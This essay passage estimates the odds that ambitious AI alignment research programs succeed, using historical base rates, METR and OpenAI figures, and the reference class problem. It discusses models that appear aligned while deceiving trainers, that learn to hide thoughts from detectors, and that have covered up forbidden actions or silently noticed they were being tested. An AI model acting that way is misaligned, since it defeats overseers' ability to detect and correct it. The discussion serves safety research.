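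Cyc is the clearest warning against persistence. Its founders dropped their own test for when to rethink the project and carried on for decades, whereas MIRI stopped and rethought its work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the same change as Anthropic's a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and chose problems where they could quickly test whether a method helped. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on a model that could tell when it was being tested. Adjusting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction had worked better than more complicated methods. A team that insists on full understanding first might never try the simple method.

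In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. The objection is especially serious for moonshots, because a program that must show results within 18 months is no longer a moonshot.

Full understanding may also be closer than the two teams think. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of the mixing seen in that model to flaws in its design and to weak tools. He finds that at least 99% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in a version with ordinary design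 improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still far from understanding a whole network. But if he is right, both teams turned away from their original goal just as it was becoming more realistic.

When estimating the odds of success, it is more useful to distinguish changes of method from changes of goal. Anthropic mostly changed its method and has kept its aim for 2027. ARIA changed both its method and its goal. Replacing a goal may be wise, but meeting the new goal can't count as success at the old one, because any program could then succeed by choosing an easier goal.

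### How little four cases show

Only two of the four programs have ended, and both fell short. Under the rule used for the historical programs, two failures lower a starting estimate of 10% only to about 8%. A single success would change the estimate far more than two more failures. If Anthropic and ARIA both miss their original goals, the estimate falls to 1/(10 + 4), or 7%. If one succeeds and the other misses, it rises to 2/14, or 14%.

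The four programs aren't independent either. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and both companies have tested their methods by planting misalignment in models. Unexpectedly fast AI progress led ARIA to change its plans and contributed to Anthropic's change. The sample also leaves out alignment research that never had a published goal, including any that has gone well.

Early scores can mislead as well. Three years into Strategic Computing, the land vehicle had passed every demonstration, so a reviewer would probably have rated it a success. People judged Dartmouth, machine translation and Cyc with decades of hindsight, but the oldest of these four programs began in 2017. Anthropic's result should come first, but people may disagree about whether it succeeded because the company never defined "reliably" or "most".

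## How alignment moonshots differ from the five programs

A base rate is only useful for a new case that resembles the old ones. Alignment moonshots differ from the five programs in several ways, some of which lower their chances and some of which raise them. The size of each effect can be expressed as a change in the odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so halving the odds gives 1 to 18, or about 5%, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, or about 18%. These adjustments are all judgments, because nobody has measured how large they should be.

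### A deadline that others set

The planners of the old programs chose their own dates, and missing them did little harm. Good machine translation arrived about sixty years late and is still useful. Alignment researchers have to finish before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, and they don't control when that happens. Yudkowsky (2022) expects in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If he is right, restraint by one developer would only delay the danger.

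A simple solution can take decades to find, and alignment researchers may not have that long. Yudkowsky writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to a small change in neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their intermediate results through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that weakens the training signal as it travels through many layers. The replacement, ReLU, is simply max(x, 0), and it works much better.

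None of the five programs reached its ambitious goal by its own method, even late, so their success rate is zero with or without a deadline. But alignment's deadline does remove the consolation that somebody else will solve the problem eventually.

A short deadline lowers the odds more than any of the other differences seems to. By Sevilla and Erdil's formula, 73 program-years without a success imply a 12% chance of success for a program that has ten years, but only about 4% for one that has three, a drop of roughly 70%. Recent evidence points to a short deadline. Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realized, and is improving faster.

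### Telling success from failure

Anyone who read about "cages of different fabrics" in an article on space biology could see that the translation had failed, but a model that only seems aligned may give the same answers as one that is. Yudkowsky argues that this problem is inherent in training, because people reward the answers they like and a model can earn that reward by deceiving them. Training can correct a model's false beliefs about the world because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects goals that match the developers' wishes in every test and differ elsewhere. Inspecting the model's internal activity can help, but he warns that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

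An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence of a passed test. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of working, and a working method passes the test 95% of the time. If a failed method passes only 1% of the time, as might be true of a good translation test, a pass raises the probability that the method works to

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009) = 91%.

If a failed method passes 30% of the time, the result is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.27), or only 26%.

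The old programs' failures could also be hard to see, though to a lesser degree. DARPA's land vehicle passed demonstrations that were poor tests of cross-country driving, and Bar-Hillel worried about translations that read smoothly but hid their errors. But outsiders could always check whether these systems worked by sending the vehicle across a field or hiring a translator. Alignment researchers get less of this feedback, so they are more likely to keep working on an idea that has failed. Halving the odds of success for an alignment moonshot seems reasonable for this reason.

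### AI systems as researchers

The five programs had to rely on human researchers. AI systems now do a growing share of research and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The old programs' goals came within reach when resources developed elsewhere became cheap, and research labor could become such a resource for alignment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. This length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

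METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment on how much a better model helps a human researcher. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered a single task, and participants could tell immediately from the program's running time whether an idea had worked.

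METR has also studied a whole company, Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

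OpenAI has even met a dated goal, by its own judgment. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had an automated "research intern" by September 2026, as planned, and was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI hopes such a system could also work on alignment. The intern, however, works under human direction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for work without human help. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

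Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures undermine forecasts based on METR's tests. He calculates that, if models must succeed 80% of the time, those forecasts imply they can handle tasks 33 times as long as they actually can in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as they can in Google's. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of fully automated research within months, but a weaker one to expect little help from AI, since the success rate on OpenAI's shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

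A more serious objection is that alignment research is harder to check than mathematics. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an alignment method will work on a much more capable system. Newsroom America summarizes METR's results on some tasks that depend on judgment. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble alignment research more than speeding up a program does. However, METR now rates the newest models' test designs as borderline acceptable, up from clearly inadequate a year ago.

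AI labor also brings the deadline closer, because the same systems speed up research on making AI more powerful. Suppose dangerous AI was T years away at the old pace. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by a and the speed of capabilities research by c, alignment researchers can complete

T × a / c

years' worth of work before the deadline, measured at the old pace. With T = 10 and both kinds of research twice as fast, they still get ten years' worth, squeezed into five. If alignment research speeds up only 1.5 times, they get 7.5 years' worth. The speed-up helps only if alignment gets more of it than capabilities research does.

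Davidson considers whether AI could keep accelerating its own development. He thinks the doubling at Anthropic shows that extra labor can help even when computing power for experiments is short, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. A shortage could also hold back alignment research, especially if companies give most of their computing power to capabilities.

How much to raise the estimate therefore depends on the moonshot. ARC wants to predict how a network will behave in new situations, and researchers can check at least some of those predictions against what the network does. Doubling the odds seems defensible for a program like that, if it has enough computing power. For a program that depends on clarifying concepts, as MIRI's did, AI labor may so far have done more to shorten the deadline than to speed up the work.

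### Experiments on existing systems

The planners of the five programs were designing machines that nobody had built. When DARPA estimated how many rules a self-driving vehicle would need, it had to extrapolate from laboratory robots. Alignment researchers can study models that already converse, write software and act on their own. They can plant a fault in a model, check whether a method finds it, and repeat the experiment the next day.

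This only helps if the lessons carry over to more capable systems, and Yudkowsky expects many of them not to. One of his examples is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He suggests that, if nothing else is known, one might guess that this problem is about average in how early it appears, so around half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still work at full scale. Yudkowsky also expects many problems to arrive at about the same time, after a rapid gain in ability.

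The same argument is somewhat encouraging now. Models have already tried to cover up forbidden actions, and some have recognized, without saying so, that they were being tested. If these are early forms of the deception Yudkowsky describes, researchers may already be able to study around half of the problems without risking a global catastrophe. He presents "half" as a guess, and the remaining problems could be the harder ones. Multiplying the odds by about 1.5, which raises 10% to 14%, allows for some benefit from studying existing models without assuming that everything learned from them will carry over.

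### Partial success

An incomplete solution to alignment could be valuable for its original purpose, because it might make a catastrophe less likely. By contrast, a machine that translated weather forecasts was no help to an agency that needed Russian physics papers in English.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20%, and a program has a 5% chance of eliminating it and a 25% chance of producing a method that reduces it by a tenth, to 18%. On average, the first outcome lowers the risk by 0.05 × 20, or 1 percentage point, and the second by 0.25 × 2, or half a point. The possibility of a partial result therefore adds 50% to the program's expected benefit. It doesn't change the 5%, which is the prior for achieving the stated goal.

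Yudkowsky sees little room for partial success. He would settle for a powerful AI that could perform some decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks almost all of the difficulty lies in getting that far, and that reducing the risk below 5% would then take only slightly more effort. He also doubts that making weak systems safe helps much, because somebody else will soon build a stronger one.

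The disagreement is largely about how a catastrophe would unfold. If everything depends on the first system able to take over, a monitor that catches half of all bad behavior might not save anyone. If the danger builds up through many smaller failures, catching half of them gives people time and information to deal with the rest. The models that have attacked real computer systems so far caused recoverable damage. This is some evidence that smaller failures come first, though it doesn't show that the largest one will be recoverable.

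### Dartmouth as a warning

These adjustments assume that the five programs are a sensible place to start. Yudkowsky instead uses one of them, Dartmouth, as a warning about optimism. He describes a familiar pattern: young scientists ignore veterans' warnings about a hard problem, fail, and become veterans themselves. The Dartmouth researchers had no veterans to warn them. Because alignment researchers may not survive their first serious failure, he wants them to adopt a veteran's pessimism before it happens.

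A consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is sure they will soon put the odds at 5% has no good reason to put them at 50% today.

But few people can be sure of that, and the same rule limits how pessimistic they should become. Suppose a researcher sees an 80% chance of running into trouble and lowering their estimate to 5%, and a 20% chance that the work goes well and they raise it to 60%. Their estimate today should be

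0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%.

Adopting the disappointed veteran's 5% straight away would ignore the possibility of good news.

Machine translation illustrates Yudkowsky's life cycle better than Dartmouth does, since Dartmouth's proposers promised only one significant advance. Dostert was confident in 1954, and within five years most American researchers shared Bar-Hillel's doubts. But Bar-Hillel went too far when he declared that no imaginable program could interpret his example of the box in the pen. Veterans are good judges of methods they have watched fail, but not necessarily of methods nobody has tried. Alignment now has its own veterans, including MIRI, whose pessimism deserves weight for the same reason but may also be wrong about untried methods.

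Yudkowsky and Soares also think money encourages optimism. Ethics Unwrapped notes that they cite Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Funders should remember this when applicants estimate their own chances, though people who warn about AI for a living have incentives too.

### Every probability needs a class

An alignment moonshot belongs to many classes. It is an ambitious AI program, an attempt to solve a scientific problem for the first time, and often a small organization with a few funders. Each class has its own success rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many treat it as a defect of frequentism, the theory that defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases.

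Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main theories of probability have the same problem. The classical theory, for example, gives equal probability to every equally possible outcome, but the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Laplace's rule gives success and failure equal weight at the start, and after five failures it puts the chance of success at 1/7, or 14%. Splitting failure into cases where the idea was wrong and cases where time ran out makes three possible outcomes, and the generalized rule then gives 1/8, or 12.5%, for the same history.

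A theory that treats probability as personal belief can avoid the problem by placing almost no restrictions on what people believe. Hájek objects that such a theory doesn't explain why anyone should use probability as a guide to action. He argues instead that every probability is conditional, so a program can have one chance of success given that it is an ambitious AI program and another given that it is a small organization, without contradiction. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of the two to act on.

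The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using a reference class so uniform that dividing it further would not change the probability. That isn't practical here, because dividing five programs further leaves groups of one or two. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) offers statistical methods that can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions, although they can't identify the right class for any single one. A funder with hundreds of grants could check whether about a tenth of those given a 10% chance of success succeeded, but alignment moonshots are too few and too slow for that check.

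The best reply to Hájek is that a funder doesn't always need to choose between reference classes. The five programs suggest a chance of success of about 14%, and Davidson's preferred class of ambitious technologies suggests about 3% for a ten-year effort. If solving the problem would be worth thousands of times what the research costs, both classes support funding it. But the two classes may lead to different decisions when the funder is choosing between the moonshot and safer research.

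### A reference class or an analogy

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objects to how people use such numbers. He noticed that "outside view" had come to cover many methods besides reference classes, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His rough estimate was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People were relying on the good reputation of reference classes to support methods that had not earned it, so he proposed dropping the term and naming the specific method used.

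Kokotajlo doesn't reject reference classes, and he mentions Davidson's as a proper use of them. But he distinguishes them from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the five programs are closer to an analogy, since there are only five and most relied on the same approach to AI. Yudkowsky's use of Dartmouth is an analogy with a single case. Kokotajlo also thinks it is backwards to claim that people must take the outside view of powerful AI because nobody has seen it arrive, since past cases are most informative when there are many. Nobody has yet completed an alignment moonshot, which is a reason to trust any class of supposedly similar programs less.

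A reviewer replied that the term still marks a useful distinction, and that people misuse many good words. Another reader found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about how something works. For a funder, the stronger reply is that a weak comparison can correct an even weaker plan. Kahneman's textbook team had only one colleague's memory of similar projects, and that memory was far more accurate than the team's own estimates.

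Kokotajlo would probably agree, since he thinks every method on his list has its uses. But he criticizes combining several methods with weights chosen by intuition and treating the result as scientifically respectable. A funder can avoid this by keeping the estimates separate, for example 14% from AI's ambitious programs, 3% from Davidson's technologies and 10% from Christiano's assessment of ARC's own plan. The differences between them show how uncertain the starting point is, which a single average would hide.
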